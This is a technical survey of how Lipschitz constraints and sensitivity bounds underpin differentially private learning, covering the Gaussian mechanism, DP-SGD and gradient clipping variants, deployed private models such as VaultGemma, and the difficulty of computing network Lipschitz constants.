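# Lipschitz-constrained neural networks and differentially private learning

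## What it means to bound the effect of one input

The output of a Lipschitz-constrained neural network can change by no more than a known multiple of the change in its input. Differentially private learning trains models on people's records while mathematically limiting what the result can reveal about any one record. Researchers have studied Lipschitz constraints mostly to stop small, deliberate changes to an image from flipping a classifier's answer, while differential privacy comes from the study of statistical databases. The two are connected because differential privacy works by adding random noise, and the amount of noise depends on the largest effect a single record can have. For an ordinary neural network, this maximum is usually unknown and may be infinite. Building Lipschitz constraints into the network provides a way to calculate it.

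The calculation is easy to get wrong because "the effect of one input" can mean several things, and limiting one of them does not necessarily limit another.

### Lipschitz constants and spectral norms

A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector (ordinary Euclidean length, unless the text says otherwise). The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which this holds. The function 3x has constant 3. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, because its slope grows without limit, but on the interval from 0 to 1 its constant is 2.

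Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are composed. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then g(f(x)) and g(f(y)) are at most L₂‖f(x) − f(y)‖ apart, which is at most L₂L₁‖x − y‖. A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers, so *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) bounds the network's constant by the product of its layers' constants. Ten layers with constant 2 give a bound of 1,024, while ten with constant 1 give 1. For this reason, much of the work on Lipschitz-constrained networks aims for layers with a constant of 1.

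The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is only an upper bound on the network's constant. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Finding the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, meaning that no one knows an efficient method that works in general, so practical methods compute a bound instead.

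A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector (the bias) and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The bias shifts every output equally, so it doesn't change the distances between them, and ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. The largest factor by which W can stretch a vector is its largest singular value, called its spectral norm. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3. Under Euclidean distance, the spectral norm is exactly the Lipschitz constant of the map x ↦ Wx. Spectral normalisation, a common way of constraining networks, divides W by an estimate of its spectral norm.

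### The same idea for datasets

Differential privacy needs a limit of the same form, with datasets in place of vectors. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record. The sensitivity of a computation f is the largest value of ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all neighbouring datasets D and D′. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, points out that sensitivity is a Lipschitz condition. If the distance between two datasets is the number of records in which they differ, then the results for datasets at distance k differ by at most k times the sensitivity.

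"Differ in one record" has two common readings. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under replace-one, both have the same size and one record takes a different value. Choosing replace-one can double the sensitivity. In a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, for example, adding or removing a number changes the total by at most 1, while swapping a −1 for a +1 changes it by 2 (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, *How to DP-fy ML*, 2023). Replace-one analyses of network training likewise call for twice the Gaussian noise, according to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026). But for the mean of a set of feature vectors, an appendix to *DPImageBench* (2025), a benchmark for generating images privately, finds the same sensitivity under both readings, because removing a record from a mean also changes the weight of all the others.

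The add-or-remove reading hides whether a person's record was in the data, while the replace-one reading hides what the record contained and allows the number of records to be released without noise, according to *A glossary of differential privacy terms*. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and Jälkö (2025) built attacks that try to tell which of two versions of a record a model was trained on. The attacks did better than the add-or-remove guarantee seemed to allow, but never better than the replace-one guarantee for the same training. A privacy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reading it uses.

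### Differential privacy and the Gaussian mechanism

A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε give stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65, so, ignoring δ, an outcome that has a 10% chance without a given person's record has at most about a 16.5% chance with it. The definition still allows a study to reveal facts about people in general. Dwork and colleagues imagine a study that finds a link between smoking and lung disease. A reader who knows that Alice smokes will conclude that she is at higher risk, but would have concluded the same whether or not she took part.

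A mechanism that publishes each record with probability δ and otherwise withholds it satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy even with ε = 0, yet it exposes δn people on average from a dataset of n records. The usual advice, which Ponomareva and colleagues repeat, is therefore to keep δ far below 1/n. They add that the Gaussian mechanism does not fail in this all-or-nothing way.

That mechanism computes f(D) and adds to each coordinate an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The classical formula for the standard deviation is

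σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ is the sensitivity in Euclidean distance. The ratio σ/Δ is the noise multiplier. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, prove a guarantee that depends on this ratio and on nothing else about f. Everything difficult about f therefore goes into finding Δ.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the mean of 1,000 values, each between 0 and 1. Replacing one value changes the sum by at most 1 and the mean by at most 0.001, so Δ = 0.001. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 the formula gives a noise multiplier of about 9.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.0097. The published figure will fall within 0.02 of the true mean about 95% of the time.

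Suppose the hospital passes the mean through a 3-Lipschitz function before adding the noise. The sensitivity bound rises to 0.003 and the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.029. In this simplest case, the noise required for privacy is proportional to the Lipschitz bound, so a loose bound adds as much noise as a true constant of the same size.

The classical formula adds more noise than necessary, and its proof covers only ε below 1, whereas Ponomareva and colleagues note that values up to 10 are commonly accepted in deep learning. In *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Balle and Wang (2018) derived the exact condition that σ must meet for any ε, which can be solved numerically. For the hospital's mean, it reduces the required standard deviation from 0.0097 to about 0.0070. Better calibration lowers the noise needed for a given sensitivity but does not change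 the sensitivity itself.

### Repeated releases and later processing

Training a network uses the same records many times, so the privacy guarantee has to cover all those uses together. Under the basic composition rule, the ε's add up and so do the δ's. Suppose the hospital answers the same question 100 times with fresh noise and wants the total to stay at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. Each answer then gets a hundredth of both, and the classical formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 1.14. The quantity being reported lies between 0 and 1, so that much noise would make the answers useless.

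Gaussian noise allows the 100 answers to be treated as a single vector, which requires far less noise. Each coordinate changes by at most 0.001 when one record changes, so the whole vector moves by at most √100 × 0.001 = 0.01. This is ten times the sensitivity of a single answer, so it requires ten times the noise, about 0.097 per answer. This makes sense because an analyst who averages the 100 answers reduces the noise by a factor of ten, to the 0.0097 that a single answer would have had. More general theorems, such as those in the University of Washington's *Lecture 15* (2025), likewise let the total ε grow roughly with the square root of the number of releases when each release has a small ε.

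The other property is post-processing. Anything computed from a private result without going back to the data is private with the same ε and δ. The hospital could add noise to the mean first and then apply its 3-Lipschitz function without weakening the privacy guarantee. If the function just multiplies by three, this order is no more accurate, because the noise triples too. In machine learning, people can query a privately trained model any number of times without weakening the guarantee, provided the queries do not themselves draw on the training records.

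### Three meanings of "one input"

In the simplest sense, bounding the effect of one input means limiting how far a small change in the input vector can move the output of a network with fixed weights. The network's Lipschitz constant bounds the ratio of the output change to the input change.

When the input vector comes from a dataset, the relevant question for privacy is how far a fixed network's output can move when one patient's record changes. This maximum change, called the sensitivity, depends on both the network's Lipschitz constant L and how it receives the hospital's 1,000 values. If the network receives only their mean, replacing one record moves the input by at most 0.001 and the output by at most 0.001L. If it receives all 1,000 values as one vector, the input can move by 1 and the output by as much as L. The records must be bounded too, because if the values had no upper limit,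 one record could move the input any distance, and even a 1-Lipschitz network could have infinite sensitivity.

Training computes the weights from the dataset, so the quantity to bound is how much the weights change when one training record changes. The network's Lipschitz constant does not bound this change. For example, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 1000 are both 1-Lipschitz, yet they differ by 1,000 at every point. A 1-Lipschitz constraint would still allow training to produce f on one dataset and g on a neighbouring dataset.

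Suppose a model computes x + b, where b is the largest value in the training dataset. If all the values are 0, training produces f(x) = x. If one value is replaced with 1000, training produces g(x) = x + 1000. The model is 1-Lipschitz in x for every b, but b reveals the unusual record's exact value.

### Input gradients and parameter gradients

A network has two kinds of derivative. The input gradient is the derivative of the output, or of the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), with respect to the input data. The parameter gradient is the derivative with respect to the weights. A Lipschitz constant limits the input gradient, since the gradient of an L-Lipschitz function with a single output has length at most L wherever it exists. Training uses the parameter gradient to update the weights.

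A network with two inputs, one layer, one output and no bias computes ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The derivative of ŷ with respect to the input x is the weight vector w, and the derivative with respect to w is x. If w = (0.6, 0.8), the input gradient has length 1 for every record, so the network is 1-Lipschitz. The parameter gradient is as long as the record, which is 50 for x = (30, 40) and 5,000 for x = (3000, 4000). One record's effect on the weights can therefore be as large as the record itself, even though the network is 1-Lipschitz.

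The loss multiplies both gradients by its slope. For squared error, (ŷ − y)², that slope is 2(ŷ − y), which grows with the size of the error. The softmax cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classification, has a bounded slope. Béthune and colleagues therefore require Lipschitz layers, a loss with a bounded slope, and inputs of bounded length.

Under those conditions, the layers' Lipschitz constants become useful for training. In a deeper network, the length of a layer's parameter gradient is at most the length of the gradient arriving from the layers above, times a bound on how strongly the layer's output responds to its own weights. For an ordinary matrix layer, this bound is the length of its input vector. The Lipschitz constants of the layers above limit the first factor, and those of the layers below limit the second when combined with bounds on the data and any biases. A bound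 on the network's response to its inputs is therefore not enough by itself to bound the parameter gradients.

Even a bound on the parameter gradient limits a record's effect on only one step of training. Suppose each step averages the gradients of a batch of b records, and no record's gradient is longer than K. If the divisor b stays fixed, adding or removing a record changes the average by at most K/b, and replacing one changes it by at most 2K/b. But the changed average produces different weights, so the next step computes every gradient at those different weights, and the change affects the rest of training. Tracking this effect through to the final weights would be infeasible for most networks.

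When training adds noise at every step, the analysis does not need to track how a changed record affects later gradients through the weights. Pillutla and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, the analysis can hold the sequence of weights fixed and count only the steps that use the changed record directly. This works because each new set of weights depends on the earlier noisy gradients, which the analysis already treats as public. DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, works this way, and its final weights are a post-processing of the noisy gradients. It limits how reliably anyone could tell from the weights which of two neighbouring datasets the trainer had used, but it does not bound the distance between the weights that the two datasets would produce.

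## How private learning came to depend on such bounds

### Noise scaled to sensitivity

Before 2006, most work on adding noise to database answers dealt with sums in which each record contributed a number between 0 and 1. One record could change such a sum by at most 1, so the size of the noise was easy to choose. In the original 2006 version of their paper, Dwork and colleagues extended the method to any function of the data by scaling the noise to the function's sensitivity S. They used Laplace noise, whose density at y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|/S). Changing one record therefore changes the density of the noisy answer by a factor of at most e^ε at every point, which is ε-differential privacy with δ = 0.

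The gain was largest for answers with many parts. Suppose a statistician publishes the number of people in each of d age bands. Earlier methods added noise in proportion to d. But moving one person to another band lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the total change is 2 regardless of d. This tighter bound on one record's effect lets the statistician add far less noise.

In the journal version, Dwork and colleagues observe that differential privacy is itself a Lipschitz condition on the map from datasets to probability distributions over outcomes. The distance between two distributions is the largest logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and the Lipschitz constant is ε. Datasets that differ in four records therefore give distributions at most 4ε apart, so a family of four gets weaker protection as a group than each member gets alone.

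The 2006 paper also covers a server that refuses any question whose sensitivity is too high. The refusal reveals nothing about the data, because sensitivity depends only on the question. This approach requires computing the sensitivity, which may be impossible for an arbitrary computer program.

### When the stated constant may be false

*Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy* (Jha and Raskhodnikova, 2011) considers a server that receives programs from clients it does not trust. A client sends a program and states its Lipschitz constant, and the server adds noise proportional to that constant to the program's output. Suppose a client states a constant of 1 but sends a program that returns 1,000,000 if Alice has a certain disease and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.5, the noise is typically a few units in size, so the answer reveals whether Alice has the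 disease.

Testing the program on random datasets would not make the server safe, since f might break its limit on only a few datasets, including the real one. The server also cannot look for violations near the real dataset and refuse to answer when it finds one, because the refusal would depend on the data and could itself reveal Alice's record.

Jha and Raskhodnikova's solution is a local filter, a randomised procedure that replaces f with another function g. This function always satisfies the stated limit, and it equals f if f already satisfied it. The filter is local because it finds g's value at the real dataset by evaluating f at a limited number of other datasets, without constructing the whole of g. The server publishes that value plus noise. The result is private even if the client lied about the limit, but in that case it is a noisy value of g instead of f.

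The drawback is that, if a dataset is a list of counts, one for each type of record, the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of types. Later work proved that general filters cannot avoid this. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) therefore focuses on functions whose values lie in a fixed range, and shows that filters for these also help with functions that have no such range.

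### Extending a well-behaved function

A filter has to cope with any program. For one particular statistic, an analyst can often design the replacement by hand. The usual tool is a Lipschitz extension, which keeps the function's values on the datasets where it is well behaved and assigns new values elsewhere without raising the Lipschitz constant. For a function with a single number as its output, an extension always exists. If f has constant c on a set S of datasets, one choice is

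g(x) = min over y in S of [f(y) + c · d(x, y)],

where d is the distance between datasets. Computing this minimum directly is usually hopeless, so researchers look for a shortcut that suits the statistic.

The number of friendships in a network of 1,000 people has a sensitivity of 999 when a record is one person together with all that person's friendships, because removing someone who is friends with everybody removes 999 friendships. Among networks in which nobody has more than 10 friends, the sensitivity is only 10.

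Kasiviswanathan, Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2013) extended the count by turning it into a flow problem. Each friendship can carry one unit in each direction, and each person can send at most 10 units and receive at most 10. The statistic is half the largest possible total flow. If nobody has more than 10 friends, every friendship carries its full two units and the statistic equals the true count. Removing a person removes at most 20 units of flow, so the statistic never changes by more than 10. If one person has 999 friends and there are no other friendships, the statistic is 10 instead of the true count of 999. The analyst accepts a large error on unusual networks in return for adding about a hundredth of the noise on every network. Machine learning researchers later made much the same tradeoff with gradient clipping.

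### Losses that are Lipschitz in the parameters

In machine learning, the thing to publish is usually a set of trained weights. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2011) found a bound on how far one record can move those weights for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. Training minimises

J(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; record i) + (Λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ℓ is a convex loss and the last term penalises large weights. They required every record to have length at most 1 and the loss to have slope at most 1. The parameter gradient of each record's loss then has length at most 1, so the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the weights.

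Now replace one record, and let J′ be the new objective and w′ its minimiser. The gradient of J′ is zero at w′. The gradients of J and J′ differ by at most 2/n at any point, so the gradient of J at w′ has length at most 2/n. But the penalty term makes the gradient of J grow by at least Λ for each unit of distance from its own minimiser w. Hence

‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2/(nΛ).

With 10,000 records and Λ = 0.01, replacing one record moves the trained weights by at most 0.02, so the trainer can use this bound to decide how much noise to add to them. The bound depends on the convexity and the penalty, as well as on a loss that is Lipschitz in the weights.

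It also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) avoided this assumption by adding noise to the gradient at every step, in proportion to the loss's Lipschitz constant L with respect to the parameters. They also showed that, for d weights confined to a fixed region, the best error any private method can guarantee grows with L, roughly as L√d/(nε).

Neither part of the argument holds for deep networks. Their losses are not convex in the weights, so replacing one record might lead training to a very different solution. Their parameter gradients also have no fixed limit. In the network ŷ = w₂w₁x, the derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂x, which can be arbitrarily large even if x never exceeds 1. A trainer could restrict the weights and derive a limit from the network's structure, as Clipless DP-SGD later did. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*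 (Abadi et al., 2016) instead leaves the weights unrestricted and scales down any example's gradient whose norm exceeds a chosen threshold.

### DP-SGD step by step

Their method, DP-SGD, repeats the following procedure thousands of times:

1. Sample a batch, including each record independently with a small probability q.
2. Compute a separate parameter gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a threshold C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). Gradients shorter than C stay as they are, and longer ones keep their direction but shrink to length C.
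4. Add up the clipped gradients, add normal noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size b.
5. Move the weights a small distance against the resulting noisy average.

Under the add-or-remove definition, one record changes the sum in step 4 by at most C, so σ is the noise multiplier. Adding noise with standard deviation σC/b after the division gives the same result.

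The trainer must also account for the total privacy loss across all steps. Random sampling reduces the loss from each step, because a record that is absent from a batch cannot affect that step and an observer does not know which batches contained it. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant to bound this total closely. In one of their examples, 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001 give an ε of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 under the best general composition theorem they considered.

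On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their network reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5, compared with 98.3% without privacy. The method spread mainly because its guarantee required no assumption about the loss or the network.

But clipping changes what the network learns. Suppose a batch holds two records with gradients (6, 8) and (0, −1), whose average is (3, 3.5). With C = 1, the first gradient shrinks from length 10 to (0.6, 0.8) while the second stays the same, so the average becomes (0.3, −0.1). This points about 68 degrees away from the true average, and its second coordinate has the opposite sign. A larger step size can't correct the direction. Raising C to 10 would restore the true average, but with σ = 1 the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the average would rise from 0.5 to 5.

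### Choosing the threshold

A trainer has to choose the clipping threshold C without knowing how long the gradients will be, and the best value depends on the task and the network. Trying many values takes computing time, and each trial on the private records uses up some of the privacy budget unless the accounting ignores it.

*Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to choose the clipping threshold C. When C is so small that every gradient gets clipped, doubling it doubles the whole update, including the noise. Doubling the step size would have the same effect, so C is redundant. Automatic clipping therefore replaces each gradient g with g/(‖g‖ + r), where r is a small positive constant. The result always has norm less than 1, so the privacy analysis stays the same.

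This rule gives short gradients a lot of weight. With r = 0.01, a gradient of length 5 is rescaled to length 0.998 and one of length 0.01 to length 0.5, so a gradient 500 times shorter counts for about half as much. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) compares this with a later rule, DP-PSAC, which divides by ‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r) instead. With a threshold of 1, DP-PSAC rescales the same two gradients to lengths of almost 1 and about 0.02. Long gradients are still cut to nearly the same length, but the short gradients of records that the network already fits well no longer outweigh the rest.

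### Computing a gradient for every record

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the whole batch in one pass and never needs the gradient of a single record. This is a large part of why training is fast on modern chips. A direct implementation of DP-SGD has to store one gradient per record. For a network with a billion weights and a batch of 100, that means 100 billion numbers, or 400 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each.

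However, clipping requires only the length of each gradient, which takes little computation to find for a matrix layer. If a record enters the layer as the vector a, and the gradient arriving from the layers above is the vector h, then the gradient for the weight matrix is haᵀ, and its length is ‖h‖ · ‖a‖. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the software can find the length of a million-entry gradient from 2,000 numbers.

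Li, Tramèr, Liang and Hashimoto (2021) extended this trick, known as ghost clipping, to language models. A first pass through the network finds the gradient lengths. The software then multiplies each record's loss by its clipping factor and runs a second backward pass, which produces the sum of the clipped gradients directly. In 2022, Bu and three colleagues proposed book-keeping, which avoids most of the extra computation of the second pass by storing the vectors h from the first pass and combining them with the inputs a afterwards.

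A text passes through the layer as many tokens (words or pieces of words), and its gradient is a sum of one product per token. The gradient's length then depends on every pair of tokens, so the computation needed for the shortcut grows with the square of the number of tokens. For long texts and small layers, computing the full gradient can require less work.

### Bias and adaptive thresholds

Better software makes clipping faster but doesn't reduce its distortion of the average, which can pull training towards the wrong answer even without noise. Suppose a model has one weight w and three records, 0, 0 and 9, and the loss for a record x is ½(w − x)². The best w is the mean, 3. With C = 1, training stops at w = 0.5, where the gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −8.5. Clipping turns the last into −1, so the three cancel. Automatic clipping with r = 0.01 stops near 0.01. Both methods give too little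 weight to the unusual record, from which the model could learn the most.

One response is to change the threshold, or the shape of the clipping, as training proceeds. *AdaCliP* (Pichapati, Suresh and colleagues, 2019) treats each coordinate of the gradient separately. According to *DP-MacAdam* (2026), the trainer subtracts a running estimate of each coordinate's mean, divides by a scale for that coordinate, clips the resulting vector to length 1, adds noise and reverses the transformation. Coordinates that vary little end up with less noise. *GeoClip* (Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025) clips along directions fitted to the correlations between coordinates.

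A simpler and more common approach, from Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, adjusts the clipping threshold C so that a fixed share of gradient norms, often half, fall below it. At each step, the trainer counts the gradients with norms below C, adds noise to the count, and uses the result to raise or lower C. The count uses the private data, so it adds some privacy loss.

In the example with three records, this rule does worse than a fixed threshold. At the right answer, w = 3, the gradients are 3, 3 and −6. Their median length is 3, so clipping turns −6 into −3. The sum is now 3, which pushes w downwards. As w falls, the median length and the threshold fall with it, and w keeps falling to 0. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, found this kind of failure in real training. Once the network fits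 the majority well, the threshold can shrink so far that records from minority classes have little influence. They propose a lower limit on C, so there is again a number to choose.

Adapting the threshold does not remove the bias by itself. Shulgin and Richtárik (2024), in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping*, proved that training with a quantile threshold has a bias like that of a constant one, and that a suitable schedule for the quantile and the step size can reduce it. Letting C grow without limit would also reduce the bias, and many convergence proofs for clipped training assume that C grows this way, but the noise added for privacy would have to grow too. Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, therefore analyse private training at an arbitrary clipping level.

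Recent methods try to adapt the clipping threshold C without an extra private count. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) sets C from the singular values of a weight matrix. The weights already come from noisy updates, so this is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss.

*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between each gradient's length and the threshold C to estimate how gradient lengths are distributed. If C = 1 and a gradient has length 0.6, the trainer can attach extra coordinates with a combined length of up to 0.8 before the extended vector's length exceeds 1. SlaClip attaches a few extra coordinates to every gradient and fills more of them the further the gradient falls short of C. Their sums over the batch show roughly what share of gradients is shorter than one fifth of C, two fifths of C, and so on. The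 extended vectors obey the same length limit, so the usual noise protects them with the same total privacy loss, and the original coordinates receive no extra noise.

The trainer can then see how many gradients reach the threshold and how many are close to zero, and adjusts the target share accordingly. Zou and colleagues report that when each method was tuned and given the same privacy budget, SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy in every setting of their main comparison. It was also less sensitive to the initial threshold. SlaClip still clips whatever exceeds C, so it can improve the trade-off between bias and noise but cannot eliminate it.

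### What deployed models use

Since 2017, Google has trained language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, by federated learning, in which many phones contribute to one model. It added formal differential privacy guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). In a new version of the system, announced in October 2026, phones upload encrypted training data. Protected hardware on Google's servers will decrypt the data only for programs that Google has published in advance, so outsiders can inspect the code that enforces the privacy guarantee.

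*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method, MF-DP-FTRL, that adds noise correlated between rounds so that part of it cancels out over time. The privacy guarantee covers everything a device contributes, so the sensitivity depends on the size of each contribution, how many rounds the device joins and how far apart those rounds are. In the old system, participation depended on when phones were charging and on WiFi. Over 5,000 rounds, one device could take part up to 8 times, at least 561 rounds apart. The new system collects the data first and plans the schedule afterwards, which limited each device to 3 appearances at least 1,822 rounds apart.

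The noise multiplier required for the same privacy guarantee fell from 9.54 to 5.16, a factor of 1.85. If the noise were independent between rounds, sensitivity would grow with the square root of the number of appearances, so going from 8 appearances to 3 would reduce the noise by a factor of only about 1.6. The wider spacing, with a noise pattern fitted to it, presumably accounts for the difference.

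In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, Daly and colleagues found no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people corrected suggestions. The privacy loss, measured in zCDP, was 0.215 instead of 0.641. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion gives ε of about 4.7 and 8.3, respectively. The models are small, with at most 10 million weights.

A noise multiplier is defined only relative to a cap on each contribution, but Daly and colleagues say much more about the schedule than about the cap. For the earlier Gboard system, Xu and colleagues (2023) clipped each phone's update and showed how to set the clipping threshold from a private estimate of a quantile of the update lengths.

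The largest private language models use ordinary DP-SGD. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion weights from scratch, using clipping code from Google's JAX-Privacy library. Sinha's June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, still presented VaultGemma as the evidence that differential privacy works at production scale. VaultGemma's training software computed full gradients for four texts at a time on each of 2,048 chips and accumulated 64 such rounds before every update. Each update therefore had room for 524,288 texts, close to the expected batch of 517,989.

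The enormous batch makes the noise tolerable. VaultGemma's noise multiplier is about 0.614, and dividing by the batch size leaves noise of about 0.0000012C in each coordinate of the average gradient. Over a billion coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04C, while the average gradient can be no longer than C. With the same multiplier and a batch of 500, the noise vector would be almost 40 times as long as the longest possible average gradient.

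VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Sinha and colleagues note that some documents could enter the training mixture up to seven times and that each copy counts separately. For seven sequences, the general rule for groups weakens the guarantee to ε ≤ 14, with a larger δ. In a test on about a million samples of training text, they gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it would continue with the next 50. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every earlier Gemma model they tested.

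Language models trained privately are still much less capable than those trained without privacy. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On the easier set of ARC science questions, it scored 51.8%, about the same as GPT-2 and almost 20 points below Gemma 3.

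## Spectral normalisation and the first bounded networks

DP-SGD clips gradients because the gradients of an ordinary network have no fixed bound. While DP-SGD was being developed, researchers working on image classifiers and generators were learning to compute and control a different quantity, the Lipschitz constant of a network with respect to its input. They were not motivated by privacy, and some of their shortcuts are unsafe in a privacy proof.

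### Measuring a trained network

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that changing an image almost imperceptibly could make a trained classifier give a wrong answer. In one set of examples, the network classified every altered photograph as an ostrich. To see how unstable such a network could be, they computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers.

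These layer bounds are modest individually, but their product is about 790,000, even excluding AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a small bound rules out harmful small changes to the input, but a large one does not prove that they exist. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training.

### Why the product is too large

The product of the layer norms would be exact if every layer's input lay in the direction that the layer stretches most. For the earlier pair of layers, diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), the product is 4 but the true Lipschitz constant is 1, because the layers stretch different coordinates.

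Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, worked out how far the product of the layers' spectral norms can exceed a network's Lipschitz constant. Between two matrix layers, ReLU can set some coordinates to zero, but it cannot rotate a vector into the direction that the next layer stretches most. If those directions are random and each matrix has one singular value far larger than the rest, each ReLU between two wide layers reduces the constant by a factor of about π relative to the product. Five matrix layers have four ReLUs between them, so the product would be about 97 times too large.

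They also trained small networks on data with two input coordinates, where a fine grid search can closely approximate the true Lipschitz constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the search found 6.6. With ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the search found 17.1. SeqLip, an improved method that analyses consecutive layers in pairs, lowered the ten-layer bound to 2,463, still 144 times the search result. For AlexNet, with different trained weights from those Szegedy and colleagues used, the product bound was 36 million and SeqLip gave about 5.5 million, but nobody knew how far either figure was from the true constant.

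Setting privacy noise by the ten-layer product would mean adding about 1,100 times as much noise as the true constant requires.

### Why nobody computes the exact constant

For a given input, each ReLU either passes its value on or blocks it. While this pattern stays the same, the network is linear and its Lipschitz constant is easy to find. Finding the constant over all inputs is difficult because a network with 100 hidden units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns.

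Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers. They started from a problem already known to be NP-hard: given vectors h₁, …, hₙ, choose a vector σ with entries between 0 and 1 that makes

(h₁·σ)² + … + (hₙ·σ)²

as large as possible. The best choice can always use only zeros and ones. Now build a network with n inputs, n hidden ReLU units and one output that adds up the hidden units. Let the entries of hᵢ be the weights from input i to the hidden units. If σ marks the open units with ones, the derivative of the output with respect to input i is hᵢ·σ, so the squared length of the input gradient is exactly the sum above. The vectors are linearly independent, which ensures that every pattern occurs for some input. Anyone who could compute the Lipschitz constant efficiently could therefore solve the original problem efficiently.

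Approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard too. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved this in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* for distance measured as either the sum of the coordinate changes or the largest coordinate change. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that approximation within any constant factor is also NP-hard for three-layer networks under Euclidean distance.

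These results apply to networks whose weights are already fixed. Someone designing a network can avoid the search by keeping each layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1, which keeps the simple bound small.

### Clipping weights and penalising slopes

The first popular use of such constraints was in generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator or critic, which tries to tell them from real ones. In *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou trained the critic to maximise the gap between its average scores for real and generated images. The largest gap that a 1-Lipschitz critic can achieve is a standard distance between the two distributions. Without the constraint, a critic could widen the gap without limit by scaling up its scores.

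"Wasserstein GAN" enforced the Lipschitz constraint by weight clipping, which moves any weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearer end after every update. Clipping bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, but the designer doesn't choose the bound directly. An m × n matrix with entries in this range has spectral norm at most 0.01√(mn), which is 1 for a 100 × 100 matrix and 10 for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. The exact value hardly matters for a GAN because it only rescales the estimated Wasserstein distance.

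Few clipped matrices have a norm near the limit. A 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are 0.01 with random signs has a norm of about 0.2 instead of 1. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) shows that very few of the functions that a clipped ReLU network can compute reach the Lipschitz constant that clipping allows. Arjovsky and colleagues called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" but kept it because it was simple and already worked well. Later work used it in private GANs, where limits on the weights help to bound parameter gradients.

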